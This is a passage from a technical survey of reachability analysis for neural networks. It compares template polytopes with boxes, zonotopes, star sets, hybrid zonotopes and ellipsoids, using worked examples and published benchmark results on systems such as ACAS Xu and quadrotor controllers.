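A calculation with the controller switched off shows why extra facets help. In this case, each step replaces p with p + v and leaves v unchanged. If p and v both start between -1 and 1, the starting set is a square of area 4. After one step, the square becomes a parallelogram whose slanted sides have normals ±(1, -1). The octagonal list contains these normals, so it encloses the parallelogram exactly. After two steps, the slanted sides have normals ±(1, -2), which are not on the list. The true area is still 4, but the enclosure has area 8 with the octagonal directions and 12 with the axis directions. A longer list is more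 likely to include a direction near each new normal.

The 2021 test covers one two-dimensional system, and the paper's text gives no areas. The test varies the number of directions but not the method of choosing them. Everett and colleagues expected better-chosen directions to improve their bounds.

### Boxes, octagons and fitted directions

In 2022, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* compared three kinds of direction list using the same mixed-integer method. Its networks choose each action with some probability. The method covers the machine's possible states with polytopes, bounds the action probabilities on each one, and cuts a polytope in two if its bounds are too far apart. It then uses the resulting polytopes to compute an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state, where a lower value means a tighter analysis.

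The study used the axis directions, the octagonal directions and a list fitted to the places where the network's preferred action changes. In the cruise-control test, a car had to go seven steps without hitting the car ahead. Some runs merged each new piece into an earlier piece that contained it, which saves time but loosens the bound. Each cell shows the bound on the probability of a crash and the run time.

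| Largest allowed spread in action probabilities | Axis | Octagonal | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, no merging | 0.040 (176 min) | 0.031 (152 min) | 0.038 (113 min) |
| 0.5, no merging | 0.17 (64 min) | 0.12 (52 min) | 0.16 (48 min) |
| 0.33, merging | 0.084 (85 min) | 0.078 (60 min) | 0.47 (70 min) |
| 0.5, merging | 0.62 (29 min) | 0.12 (30 min) | 0.53 (34 min) |

The octagonal directions gave the lowest bound in every row. The method also ran faster with them than with the axis directions in three of the four rows, even though octagons have more facets, because it needed fewer polytopes. In the first row, it made 7,609 polytopes with octagonal directions and 11,334 with axis directions. More directions can therefore save time when a method keeps splitting until it reaches a set accuracy.

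The study concludes that the fitted directions improved neither time nor precision. This understates the results without merging, where the fitted list was the fastest and slightly tighter than the axis list. With merging, it did much worse than the octagonal list. The authors suspect that the fitted directions produce large pieces that overlap the unsafe region.

Results on the other two systems were mixed. For a bouncing ball with a wide range of starting states, the analysis with octagonal directions proved that the ball does not stop bouncing within 20 steps, while axis directions with the same settings left a failure probability of up to 0.63. For an inverted pendulum, only runs with axis directions finished within the time limit.

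We can't determine from this experiment how much tighter each enclosure was. The method cuts polytopes along the same directions that define their facets, so a bound may be lower because of better cuts, a closer fit, or both.

### The adaptive rule against other tools

In 2022, Entesari and Fazlyab tested their rule for deriving directions from the network's weights on two systems. One was the double integrator, whose controller had hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons. The other was a quadrotor with six state variables, which they followed for 12 steps of 0.1 seconds each.

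They compared their method with ReachLP and with ReachLipBnB, the branch and bound method based on Lipschitz constants. ReachLP can split the set of initial states into a uniform grid or use simulations to guide the splitting. At each step, the guided version splits the piece whose enclosure extends farthest beyond the simulated states.

| System and method | Directions bounded | Total time (s) | Time per direction (s) |
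|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator, adaptive rule | 74 | 9.96 | 0.134 |
| Double integrator, ReachLP guided | 24 | 1.078 | 0.045 |
| Double integrator, ReachLP uniform | 24 | 5.95 | 0.248 |
| Double integrator, ReachLipBnB | 24 | 2.45 | 0.102 |
| Quadrotor, adaptive rule | 426 | 213.67 | 0.501 |
| Quadrotor, ReachLP guided | 144 | 18.8 | 0.13 |
| Quadrotor, ReachLipBnB | 192 | 2,170 | 11.3 |

On the quadrotor, ReachLP with a uniform grid had not finished after 27 hours.

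The adaptive method took about nine times as long as guided ReachLP on the double integrator, because it bounded three times as many directions and spent three times as long on each. On the quadrotor, it was 11 times slower than guided ReachLP. It was 10 times faster than ReachLipBnB, even though it bounded more than twice as many directions.

Entesari and Fazlyab judge tightness from plots and give no areas or volumes. For the double integrator, they find their sets considerably tighter, especially after many steps. For the quadrotor, they plot two of the six state variables and describe those sets as tight even after 12 steps.

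Each tool used its own directions, bounding method and way of splitting, so these results do not show that the directions caused the improvement. The adaptive method runs a branch-and-bound search along each direction to find the maximum to within a tolerance. ReachLP uses CROWN's linear bounds on each piece of the initial set and doesn't search for the maximum.

The methods also differ in how they chain the steps. ReachLP encloses the states after each step and uses that enclosure as the input set for the next. Entesari and Fazlyab instead treat all the steps so far as one network and compute every offset from the initial box, so the excess in one polytope doesn't carry over to the next.

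This difference can have a large effect even if the directions are the same. Suppose each step rotates a square of area 4 by 45 degrees. After two steps, the square has turned by 90 degrees and covers its original region, so a box computed directly from the initial square has an area of 4. If we instead enclose the output of each step in a box and pass that box to the next step, the area is 8 after one step and 16 after two. The advantage that Entesari and Fazlyab saw after many steps could come partly from avoiding this growth.

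Everett and colleagues' 2021 experiments show how much factors other than the facet directions can matter. In their main comparison, every method enclosed the states in axis-aligned boxes. The error was the area of the enclosure divided by the area of the smallest box around simulated states, minus 1. Cutting the initial set into 16 pieces reduced ReachLP's error from 1,590 to 34. A semidefinite relaxation without cutting had an error of 207.

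The quadrotor test may also have been easy for the adaptive rule. Its initial box has sides of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.05 for the positions and 0.0002 for each velocity. Few neurons are likely to switch between active and inactive over such a small box, so the set of next states is probably close to a linear image of the box. Larger initial sets could produce shapes that the rule fits less well.

### A comparison that would isolate the directions

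To isolate the effect of the directions, an experiment would change only the list of directions and keep the network, the initial box, the bounding method and its tolerance fixed. It would compute every offset from the initial box.

One of the lists should have as many directions as the adaptive list, but chosen without using the network, for example evenly spaced or at random. On the double integrator, the adaptive rule used about 12 directions per step while the other tools used four, and extra directions can help even if they aren't chosen carefully. For a flat segment of length 2, going from four evenly spaced directions to 12 reduces the largest possible error from 1 to 0.27.

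Adding these comparisons would have taken little time. Each offset is computed from the initial box independently of the others, so it can be reused in any list that contains the same direction. At 0.134 seconds per direction, bounding the four axis directions over the six steps of the double integrator would have taken about 3 seconds. For the quadrotor, the axis directions would have taken about 72 seconds, and the full octagonal list, with 72 directions per step, about seven minutes.

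In two dimensions, the area of each polytope is a simple measure of tightness. Volumes are harder to compute in six dimensions, but one can compare the polytope's extent with that of simulated states along many random test directions. Each test requires solving one linear program, without running the verifier again.

The experiment should also be repeated with more than one bounding method, because the benefit of better directions depends on how tight the offsets are. For example, linear bounds give the small network's exact offsets in seven of the eight octagonal directions, but along (1, 1) they give 3 instead of 2, or 2.5 if we cut the input box into four squares. The table shows the area of each polytope, and the true output set has an area of 2.

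| Directions | Linear bounds, whole input box | Linear bounds, four squares | Exact offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axis (4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Octagonal (8) | 3.5 | 2.875 | 2 |

Switching from axis directions with linear bounds to octagonal directions with exact offsets halves the area from 4 to 2. Changing only the directions reduces the area by 0.5, and changing only the bounds doesn't reduce it at all. The other 1.5 of the reduction requires both changes, so the directions' share of the improvement has no single value. Comparing two complete tools gives only the equivalent of the table's top-left and bottom-right cells.

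In 2026, Khalife and colleagues instead kept the directions fixed and changed the bounding method. For their aircraft controller, with 180 directions in each of two planes, the semidefinite bounds were on average about 1.2% tighter than those of α-CROWN, but took 28.5 seconds, compared with 3.6 seconds for α-CROWN.

### Directions inside the network

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 appear to vary only the directions used to enclose a network's output set. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025), in *Efficient Norm-Based Reachable Sets via Iterative Dynamic Programming*, optimise the shape of the set instead of comparing lists of directions. They enclose a system's states in norm balls reshaped by a matrix. If the norm is the largest absolute coordinate, each ball is a slanted box whose facet normals are the rows of the matrix and their negatives. Repeatedly optimising how the matrix changes over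 time gives tighter final sets, and the enclosure is valid no matter when the optimisation stops. They study dynamical systems, so their result does not measure how the directions affect a neural network's bounds.

Khalife and colleagues report the most detailed recent results for neural networks. They varied the facet directions of the polytopes around hidden layers. These directions affect the output bounds because they determine the limits l and u on each neuron's input in the next layer. When the limits are -r and r, the upper line for an undecided ReLU lies r/2 above the true value at zero, so halving the limits halves this gap.

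Suppose we add a third neuron to the small network, with input z = y₁ + y₂ - 2.5. The square around the first layer's outputs allows z to reach 1.5, so we can't tell from the square whether the neuron is ever active. Adding the direction (1, 1) with its exact offset of 2 limits z to -0.5, which proves that the neuron is always inactive and outputs zero. The semidefinite offset of 2.41 would also prove this, but the linear relaxation's offset of 3 would not. The new neuron's weights are (1, 1), so choosing directions from the singular vectors of the next layer's weight matrix would find this direction.

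Khalife and colleagues tested the axis directions plus 25 singular vectors per layer on the ACAS Xu networks. The resulting neuron intervals were on average 39.3% narrower than with interval arithmetic at the fifth hidden layer and 61.9% narrower at the sixth. Interval arithmetic's excess width builds up from layer to layer, so there is more to remove in deeper layers. With further directions, such as those for pairs of neurons, they report a reduction of about 96–98% at the sixth layer.

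The figures of 39.3% and 61.9% reflect both the directions and the bounding method, because the baseline uses interval arithmetic instead of semidefinite programs. The effect of the extra directions is clearer at the sixth layer, where both lists of directions used semidefinite programs. The average width fell from 38.1% of the baseline to about 2–4%, making the intervals roughly 10 to 19 times narrower.

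Khalife and colleagues do not say how many directions the longer list contained or how long it took. Extra directions add the most time in the deepest layers, since each direction took 14.2 seconds at the sixth layer but 0.03 seconds at the first. The team ran the directions within each layer in parallel to reduce the total time.

The tighter neuron limits also improved the final bounds. With the shorter list, adding the hidden-layer polytopes narrowed the output intervals by 27–30%, while the constraints in the final semidefinite program stayed the same. Other verifiers can use the limits too, and giving them to α-CROWN narrowed its output intervals by about 33%. Khalife and colleagues report no output widths for the longer list, so it is unclear how much the far narrower intervals at the sixth layer would narrow the output intervals in that case.

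If the only aim is to tighten the next layer's limits, it is more direct to use the rows Wᵢ of the next weight matrix and their negatives as the directions. Neuron i has the input Wᵢ·y + bᵢ, so bounding y along Wᵢ and -Wᵢ gives its upper and lower limits immediately. With semidefinite programs, these limits can't be looser than those obtained from a polytope with other directions. Linear programming over that polytope expresses Wᵢ as a weighted sum of its directions and adds their offsets with the same weights. Adding the corresponding matrix inequalities with those weights proves the same bound along Wᵢ, and solving the semidefinite program for Wᵢ itself may lower it. For a next layer of 50 neurons, this takes 100 directions, whereas the axis directions and 25 singular vectors make at least 125. Khalife and colleagues do not report results for the directions Wᵢ and -Wᵢ.

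## Comparison with boxes, zonotopes, star sets and exact output sets

A verifier can bound a network's outputs along chosen directions without describing the set of values at each layer. Most other enclosure methods start from the input set and work through the network, using the set computed for one layer to enclose the outputs of the next. Each method uses one family of shapes, which determines how much excess each layer adds and how long the computation takes.

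The small network has one linear layer, which computes s and t, and one ReLU layer. So a single pass is enough to compare each method's result with the exact output set, the triangle of area 2.

### Boxes and zonotopes

A box stores a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. A linear layer turns the limits on its inputs into limits on each of its outputs, and a ReLU layer raises negative limits to zero. This method, called interval arithmetic, takes about as much computation as running the network twice. For the small network, it gives the square of area 4.

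A zonotope stores a centre m and a list of vectors gⱼ, called generators. It contains every point m + Σβⱼgⱼ with each βⱼ between -1 and 1. A linear layer multiplies the centre and the generators by W and adds b to the centre, a rule that *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) also uses. This step is exact. The small network's input box has the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1), which become (1, 1) and (1, -1) and describe exactly the diamond of possible pairs (s, t).

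The standard ReLU step encloses each undecided neuron between the upper line of the linear relaxation and a parallel line through the origin. When the input s is between -2 and 2, the output y₁ lies between s/2 and s/2 + 1, so y₁ = s/2 + 1/2 + β/2 for some β between -1 and 1. This β adds a new generator. For tanh, *From Points to Sets* (2026) uses a similar band with the slope of the line joining the curve's points at l and u.

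After this step, the small network's zonotope has the centre (1/2, 1/2) and the generators (1/2, 1/2), (1/2, -1/2), (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2). Its area is 7, compared with 4 for the box, because the lower lines allow outputs down to -1. Cutting off the negative outputs would reduce the area to 3.5, but the remaining shape would not be a zonotope because it would not be symmetric about a centre.

Each undecided neuron adds a generator, so the zonotope for an ACAS Xu network with five inputs and 300 neurons can have 305 generators. Tools often replace some generators with fewer, larger ones. This step, called order reduction, saves time but enlarges the set.

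*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) passed zonotopes repeatedly through learned models of two systems, for up to 40 time steps. The zonotopes became more than 100 times larger than the set of sampled states. A separate check for effects of order reduction didn't change the median step at which they reached this ratio, which suggests that most of the excess came from something else. The sampled set shrank by a factor of more than 10,000, so the ratio could grow even when the zonotope didn't.

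### Polynomial zonotopes

In a polynomial zonotope, the weights on the generators can be products and powers of shared factors, such as α₁² or α₁α₂, where each factor lies between -1 and 1, so the set can have curved sides and be non-convex. Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) include in their definition a second group of generators with independent weights, as in an ordinary zonotope, which can represent approximation errors.

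A ReLU step can now use a quadratic approximation. For z between -2 and 2, z²/4 + z/2 + 1/8 is never more than 1/8 from the ReLU, whereas the midline of the zonotope's band can be off by 1/2. Applying this quadratic to both neurons of the small network gives a set of area 3.35, less than half the zonotope's. But the set's upper limit on y₁ is 2.25, while the zonotope's is exactly 2.

Polynomial zonotopes are particularly useful when the network multiplies two uncertain quantities. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues study analog networks, in which small manufacturing differences change the weights, so each layer multiplies a set of weights by a set of neuron values. Their method took 3.37 seconds for each input to a small image classifier, whereas simulating 1,000 variations of the circuit took 84,409 seconds. The computed sets assume that circuit parameters vary by at most three standard deviations,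 and they guarantee nothing outside that range. They contained about 99% of the simulated outputs.

### Star sets

A star set, like a zonotope, consists of a centre plus weighted vectors, but linear inequalities limit the weights. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) write it as all points c + Σαᵢvᵢ with Pα ≤ q in *NNV3*, which describes the latest version of NNV, a verification tool built around star sets. A linear layer changes only c and the vectors vᵢ, and intersecting the set with a half-space adds one row to P.

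At an undecided ReLU, the exact method splits the star set in two, one part for each sign of the neuron's input. The approximate method keeps a single set and adds a new weight for the neuron's output, along with the three inequalities of the linear relaxation, which bound a triangle around the ReLU's graph.

For the small network, the approximate star set has four weights, x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂. The upper lines require s ≥ 2y₁ - 2 and t ≥ 2y₂ - 2. Since |s| + |t| is at most 2, y₁ + y₂ is at most 3 whenever both outputs exceed 1. The star set is therefore the square of area 4 minus a corner of area 0.5, so its area is 3.5.

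Star sets need more storage than zonotopes, and finding a neuron's exact limits over the set requires solving linear programs. For an ACAS Xu network, the approximate star set can have 305 weights and 910 inequalities. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) reports that its vehicle model needs on the order of 100,000 numbers for a star set but only about 10 for a zonotope. The zonotope figure counts two numbers per dimension, which is enough for a box but not for a zonotope with slanted sides.

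Tran, Yang and colleagues (*NNV*, 2020) compared zonotopes, approximate star sets and exact star sets on two properties of 45 ACAS Xu networks. Each property holds for 42 of the networks. Zonotopes proved the first property for two networks and the second for one, while approximate star sets proved them for 29 and 32. The exact star method gave a definite answer for every network, but it took 1,371 seconds on the first property, compared with 52 for approximate star sets and 3 for zonotopes.

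Tumlin and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026, with 20 instances of each property and a 900-second limit per instance. These are the results for the first property.

| Method | Proved | Violation found | Unknown | Timed out | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds (MathWorks library) | 0 | 3 | 17 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Relaxed star | 1 | 2 | 17 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Approximate star | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0.69 |
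| Exact star | 8 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 58.23 |

The relaxed star is a looser version of the approximate star that takes less time to compute. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) notes that the relaxed star always contains the approximate star, which in turn contains the exact set. The approximate method proved more instances than the exact one because it never timed out. The exact method's mean running time must have been calculated without the timeouts, since nine runs of 900 seconds would alone raise it above 400 seconds. On the second property, the two methods proved nine instances each.

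### Exact unions and hybrid zonotopes

A method that computes the exact union of polytopes can store each one as a list of inequalities or a list of corners. For every undecided neuron, it cuts each polytope along the plane where the neuron's input is zero and sets that input to zero on the negative side, so the number of polytopes can grow exponentially. Tran and colleagues also tried a version that stores inequalities and found that it timed out on most ACAS Xu networks, partly because linear layers are slow to apply to inequalities.

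Linear layers are easy to apply to a polytope stored as a list of corners, since each corner is just multiplied by W and shifted by b. *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks* (Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo, 2023) uses this form. To cut a polytope, its method first finds the edges by solving a small mixed-integer problem for every pair of corners. A five-dimensional box has 32 corners and therefore 496 pairs.

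Their approximate version takes the convex hull of the corners and cut points after the ReLU, which gives the exact triangle for the small network. However, the steps they describe cut only the edges, so the hull can miss some outputs in higher dimensions. For example, suppose a layer computes x₁, x₂ and 3 - x₁ - x₂ before the ReLU, for inputs between -1 and 1. The input (0, 0) gives the output (0, 0, 3), but the only points in the hull whose first two coordinates are zero are those from (0, 0, 4) to (0, 0, 5).

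A hybrid zonotope stores the whole union as one object, using ordinary weights between -1 and 1, binary weights equal to -1 or 1, and linear equations that link them. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses it for networks whose hidden values carry over to the next time step. Each undecided ReLU adds four ordinary weights, one binary weight and three equations. For the small network, 10 ordinary weights, two binary weights and six equations describe the triangle exactly.

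Storage now grows in proportion to the number of undecided neurons, but using the set can still take exponential time. For example, finding a coordinate's exact range requires solving two mixed-integer programs. Zhang and Xu avoid solving these programs for neurons inside the network by taking the neurons' bounds from CROWN. Looser bounds make the description larger, but the set is still exact.

They can also limit the number of binary weights. The method ranks undecided neurons by the area of their relaxation triangle, -l·u/2, keeps the neurons with the largest triangles exact and relaxes the rest. In the small network, both triangles have area 2, so either neuron could come first. The resulting set has area 3.5 with no binary weights, 3 with one and 2 with two.

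### Ellipsoids

An ellipsoid is defined by a centre and a matrix, so the storage it needs doesn't depend on how many neurons the network has. A linear layer maps an ellipsoid to another ellipsoid, but a ReLU doesn't. The semidefinite method that bounds facets can also enclose a network's outputs in an ellipsoid directly, as Khalife and colleagues note.

An ellipsoid can't have flat sides or corners. Even the smallest ellipse around the small network's triangle has area 4.84, which is larger than the box's area, so a better verifier could not produce an ellipse smaller than the box. Ellipsoids are more useful for finding a set of states that a control system never leaves. Khalife and colleagues compute such an ellipsoid for a car suspension whose actuator force is limited to 100 newtons. Their tighter description of that limit gives an ellipsoid that lies inside the one from a standard method.

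### Drawing a template polytope around another set

A template polytope can enclose any of these sets, because it needs only an upper bound along each direction. For the convex sets, these bounds are straightforward to compute:

- For a box with centre m and half-widths rᵢ, the bound along c is c·m + Σ|cᵢ|rᵢ.
- For a zonotope, it is c·m + Σ|c·gⱼ|.
- For an ellipsoid of points m + Bu with |u| ≤ 1, it is c·m + |Bᵀc|.
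- For a star set, it is the maximum of a linear program.

For a union of polytopes, the bound in each facet direction is the largest bound over all the pieces. For a hybrid zonotope, finding the bound requires solving a mixed-integer program. For a polynomial zonotope, the exact bound is the maximum of a polynomial, but an upper bound on that maximum is enough. In all three cases, the enclosing polytope contains the set's convex hull, so it fills in any gaps in the set.

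For the small network, the zonotope formula gives a bound of 1 + 1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 3 along (1, 1). The table lists this bound alongside each set's area and the width of the interval the set allows for y₁.

| Enclosure of the small network's outputs | Area | Bound along (1, 1) | Width of y₁ interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Zonotope | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Polynomial zonotope, quadratic ReLU step | 3.35 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
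| Approximate star set | 3.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Hybrid zonotope, one neuron relaxed | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Smallest ellipse | 4.84 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Template with axes and (1, 1), relaxed offsets | 3.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Template with axes and (1, 1), exact offsets | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Exact union, exact star or full hybrid zonotope | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The template with relaxed offsets is the same set as the approximate star, because both use the same upper lines and the normals of the star's sides are all among the template's directions. Replacing the template's offset of 3 along (1, 1) with the exact value of 2 gives the triangle without changing any directions. The approximate star would need a split or an extra inequality to do the same.

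Bounding sets along a few directions can also save time when sets must be added. If a disturbance can shift the state by any vector in a second set, the bound on the shifted state along each direction is the sum of the two sets' bounds. *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) uses this rule because adding two zonotopes in full would increase the number of generators, whereas adding their bounds produces only one number per direction.

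### The link between inputs and outputs

An enclosure of the outputs doesn't record which input produced which output. This matters in a feedback loop, where the next state depends on both the current state and the controller's output. Suppose the small network's first output changes the state x₁ to x₁ - y₁. If we know only that x₁ lies between -1 and 1 and that y₁ lies between 0 and 2, we can conclude only that the new state lies between -3 and 1. But y₁ is large only when x₁ + x₂ is large, and the new state actually always lies between -1 and 1.

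Zonotopes and star sets keep part of this link, because the weights that describe the inputs remain in the description of the outputs. Both give a range of -2 to 1 for the new state, and the remaining excess comes from the ReLU relaxation. Order reduction can merge the shared generators and weaken the link. Polynomial zonotopes keep it through their shared factors. Exact stars and hybrid zonotopes keep it fully and give the true range. Boxes, ellipsoids and template polytopes around the outputs discard the link.

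Tran and colleagues found that this property of star sets prevents the rapid growth in excess that occurred with ordinary polyhedra in control loops. Zhang and Xu store pairs of initial and later states in a single set. Restricting the initial state gives the states that can follow, and restricting the later state gives the initial states that could have led to it.

In the small network, for example, y₁ ≥ 1.5 requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5, which restricts the inputs to a triangle of area 0.125. With the relaxed neuron, the condition becomes x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and the triangle has area 0.5. We can't use a template polytope around y alone to find which inputs lead to a given output, but we can add the inputs to the network's outputs and choose directions that combine the two. For instance, bounding x₁ - y₁ from both sides gives the range from -1 to 1 if the offsets are exact.

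### Output widths on random tanh networks

Khalife and colleagues compared three of these approaches with their semidefinite method in 2026. NNV used approximate star sets, CORA used zonotopes, and α-CROWN used linear bound propagation with 20 optimisation steps. The first test used random networks with tanh activations and two outputs. Each network had 10, 20 or 40 inputs and two, four or six hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and each input ranged from -1 to 1. The team averaged the results over 100 networks for each of the 27 architectures.

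The table shows eight of the 27. A positive percentage means that the tool's output intervals were wider than the semidefinite method's.

| Inputs, hidden layers, neurons per layer | NNV | CORA | α-CROWN | Semidefinite time (s) | α-CROWN time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 16 | +35.7% | +15.8% | -1.5% | 0.59 | 3.35 |
| 10, 6, 16 | +57.2% | +10.7% | -24.5% | 3.66 | 23.16 |
| 10, 2, 64 | +68.8% | +25.1% | +2.0% | 10.82 | 4.03 |
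| 10, 6, 64 | +82.8% | +22.4% | +10.1% | 300.8 | 22.6 |
| 40, 2, 16 | +35.5% | +15.7% | +2.6% | 1.65 | 3.80 |
| 40, 6, 16 | +61.4% | +10.0% | -13.8% | 6.29 | 22.44 |
| 40, 2, 64 | +65.4% | +22.7% | +18.7% | 17.67 | 3.29 |
| 40, 6, 64 | +87.6% | +29.1% | +24.8% | 378.0 | 21.7 |

Across all 27 architectures, NNV's intervals were 35.5% to 103.8% wider than the semidefinite method's, and CORA's were 10.0% to 36.4% wider. CORA took at most 0.13 seconds per network. α-CROWN did best on narrow, deep networks. With 16 neurons per layer, its intervals were 7.9% narrower than the semidefinite method's on average and 24.5% narrower in the best case. With 64 neurons per layer, its intervals were always wider, by up to 26.6%.

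The semidefinite method's advantage comes from the nine inequalities that describe tanh. When Khalife and colleagues replaced them with two standard ones, the intervals became 38.7% to 94.8% wider, which made them wider than CORA's and α-CROWN's in all eight architectures shown here. The simpler version took 40% to 95% less time.

The ranking of the tools varied with the network. CORA's zonotopes were tighter than NNV's star sets on the tanh networks but much looser on the ReLU networks of ACAS Xu. The tanh networks had random weights, so trained ones could behave differently. The running times are only roughly comparable because α-CROWN ran on a cloud GPU and the other tools on a desktop computer.

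### An aircraft controller and ACAS Xu

The second test used 180 directions in each of two output planes of the aircraft controller, a trained tanh network with 27 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The semidefinite offsets were 1.2% tighter than α-CROWN's and, on average, 6.4% tighter than NNV's. The semidefinite method took 28.5 seconds, NNV 18.6, α-CROWN 3.6 and CORA 0.19. α,β-CROWN confirmed that the semidefinite offsets were valid, which helps protect against programming errors, but it didn't determine how far the offsets were above the true maxima.

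The differences were much larger on ACAS Xu. This table gives the width of each output's interval, averaged over the networks, for the input set of the property y₁ ≤ 1500. The three semidefinite rows differ in whether the constraints link neurons to each other and whether template polytopes around the hidden layers tighten the neurons' limits.

| Method | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ | y₅ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
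| Semidefinite, linked neurons and hidden-layer polytopes | 93.1 | 75.5 | 77.4 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 258 s per bound |
| Semidefinite, linked neurons | 128.2 | 107.9 | 110.9 | 126.4 | 120.5 | 239 s per bound |
| Semidefinite, separate neurons | 182.2 | 150.0 | 156.3 | 179.5 | 172.2 | 8.3 s per bound |
| NNV | 332.0 | 255.9 | 268.4 | 308.2 | 305.5 | 5.9 s per network |
| α-CROWN | 373.3 | 288.4 | 302.5 | 347.2 | 344.1 | 3.1 s per network |
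| CORA | 5,241.5 | 4,454.8 | 4,657.4 | 4,963.8 | 4,799.3 | 0.16 s per network |

A box's volume is the product of its interval widths, so small differences in width can add up to a large difference in volume. NNV's average widths are about 3.5 times those of the tightest method, so a five-dimensional box with NNV's widths has roughly 500 times the volume of one with the tightest method's widths.

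The tightest intervals took much longer to compute. Five outputs need ten bounds at 258 seconds each, or 2,580 seconds of solver time per network, excluding the time for the hidden-layer polytopes. α-CROWN bounds all five outputs in 3.1 seconds. The simplest semidefinite version is a reasonable compromise, since ten bounds take 83 seconds and its intervals are about half as wide as α-CROWN's.

α-CROWN would probably compare better if it were given as much time as the semidefinite methods. Cutting each of the five input ranges into three makes 243 pieces. At 3.1 seconds each, α-CROWN could bound all of them in about 750 seconds, less than a third of the time of the tightest semidefinite method. Taking the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound over the pieces would probably give intervals much narrower than 373.3. Khalife and colleagues did not test this.

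They also didn't use a complete verifier to find the true widths, although they acknowledge that more time could give tighter or even exact bounds, so the interval of width 93.1 might be close to the truth or several times too wide. α,β-CROWN proved every true ACAS Xu property in the 2026 competition, so computing the true widths seems feasible for at least some of these networks.

### What widths and planar projections miss

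The ACAS Xu results cover only the axis directions. In the small network, the box, the approximate star and the exact set have areas of 4, 3.5 and 2, but their y₁ intervals all have width 2, so comparing those widths would rank them as equal. Comparing widths also ignores the slanted sides of star sets and zonotopes, which can be enough to prove a requirement that compares two outputs. Several ACAS Xu properties compare outputs in this way, so the table doesn't show how much the tighter methods would help with them.

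The aircraft test covers more directions, but each lies in either the (y₁, y₂) plane or the (y₃, y₄) plane. Let P and Q be the polygons for these two planes. Their Cartesian product P × Q encloses the four-dimensional output set. Along a direction (a, b), the extent of P × Q is the extent of P along a plus the extent of Q along b. The network can reach this total only if one input maximises both a·(y₁, y₂) and b·(y₃, y₄).

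For example, suppose we add two outputs to the small network, y₃ = y₁ and y₄ = y₂. Both polygons are then the exact triangle of area 2, and their product has four-dimensional volume 4. The true output set is a flat triangle with volume 0. The difference y₁ - y₃ is always 0, but the product allows values up to 2. More directions in the two planes would not tighten the product, because both polygons are already exact. A single query along (1, 0, -1, 0) would return the offset 0.

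Planar projections can still prove that no output is unsafe, provided the projected enclosure doesn't meet the projection of the unsafe region. If the projections overlap, the test is inconclusive, because a shared point may come from one four-dimensional point in the enclosure and a different one in the unsafe region. For the aircraft controller, the octagonal list has 16 directions that combine one output from each plane. Bounding them at 0.08 seconds each would have added about 1.3 seconds to the 28.5.

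### Which representation suits which task

Boxes are a good first step because they take little computation, and a verifier can use them to find neurons that never switch between active and inactive. When boxes are too loose, zonotopes are more precise and still take little computation if the input set is small or the analysis consists mostly of linear maps and sums. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates* uses zonotopes while training a network, which requires recomputing the enclosure many times.

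Polynomial zonotopes are better suited to products of uncertain quantities, such as those that uncertain weights introduce. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) uses them to estimate a camera's position and orientation because they can represent sums and products of uncertain measurements exactly. Even a tight representation can't compensate for too much uncertainty. One of Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues' classifiers was 98% accurate with its intended weights. The method could verify correct answers on 96% of the test inputs when the circuit parameters varied by up to one standard deviation, but on only 27% when they varied by up to three.

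Star sets are useful when an engineer also wants to know which inputs cause a violation. They also cover the widest range of networks, including video classifiers and graph neural networks. Tumlin and colleagues verified 69 of 100 digit images when all the weights in one layer could change by up to 0.2% of the layer's weight range, compared with 13 for an earlier method. For networks too large for these methods, NNV can construct a star set from samples. This set contains a new output only with a stated probability, so a bound computed from it isn't a valid offset.

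Hybrid zonotopes are well suited to computing unions and finding which states lead to a target. *pyspect* (2025) uses them to check requirements about the order of events, which involve unions, intersections and complements of sets. Zhang and Xu's limit on binary weights lets the user give up some accuracy to save time.

A template polytope is most useful when the result must be an explicit convex set of fixed size, or when the requirements are linear inequalities. Two polytopes with the same directions are easy to intersect, because one just keeps the smaller offset along each direction, so *A Cegar-centric Bounded Reachability Analysis for Compositional Affine Hybrid Systems* (2025) converts its sets to template polytopes before intersecting them. One could combine tools in the same way, for example by running both α-CROWN and the semidefinite method on the tanh networks and keeping the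 smaller offset in each direction.

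## Case studies in feedback control

Analyzing a feedback loop requires an explicit set of states at every step, because each set is the input set for the next step. The safety condition in *ReachLipBnB* (2022) requires that each of these sets contain no unsafe states and that the last one lie inside a goal set.

Many machines move continuously while the controller acts only at intervals. At each control step, *POLAR-Express* (2023) therefore encloses the network's outputs over the current set of states, then encloses all the states the machine passes through until the next action. The enclosure at the end of the interval becomes the starting set for the next step. A proof that ignored the states between actions could miss a vehicle hitting an obstacle.

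### The wrapping effect

Control engineers use the term "wrapping effect" for the growth of error from one step's enclosure to the next. Entesari and Fazlyab, citing Neumaier (1993) for the term, note that the effect gets worse when the loop contains a neural network.

In the earlier example of a square that turns by 45 degrees per step, the square's true area stays at 4, but enclosing each result in a box doubles the box's area every time. After ten steps, the box has an area of 4,096.

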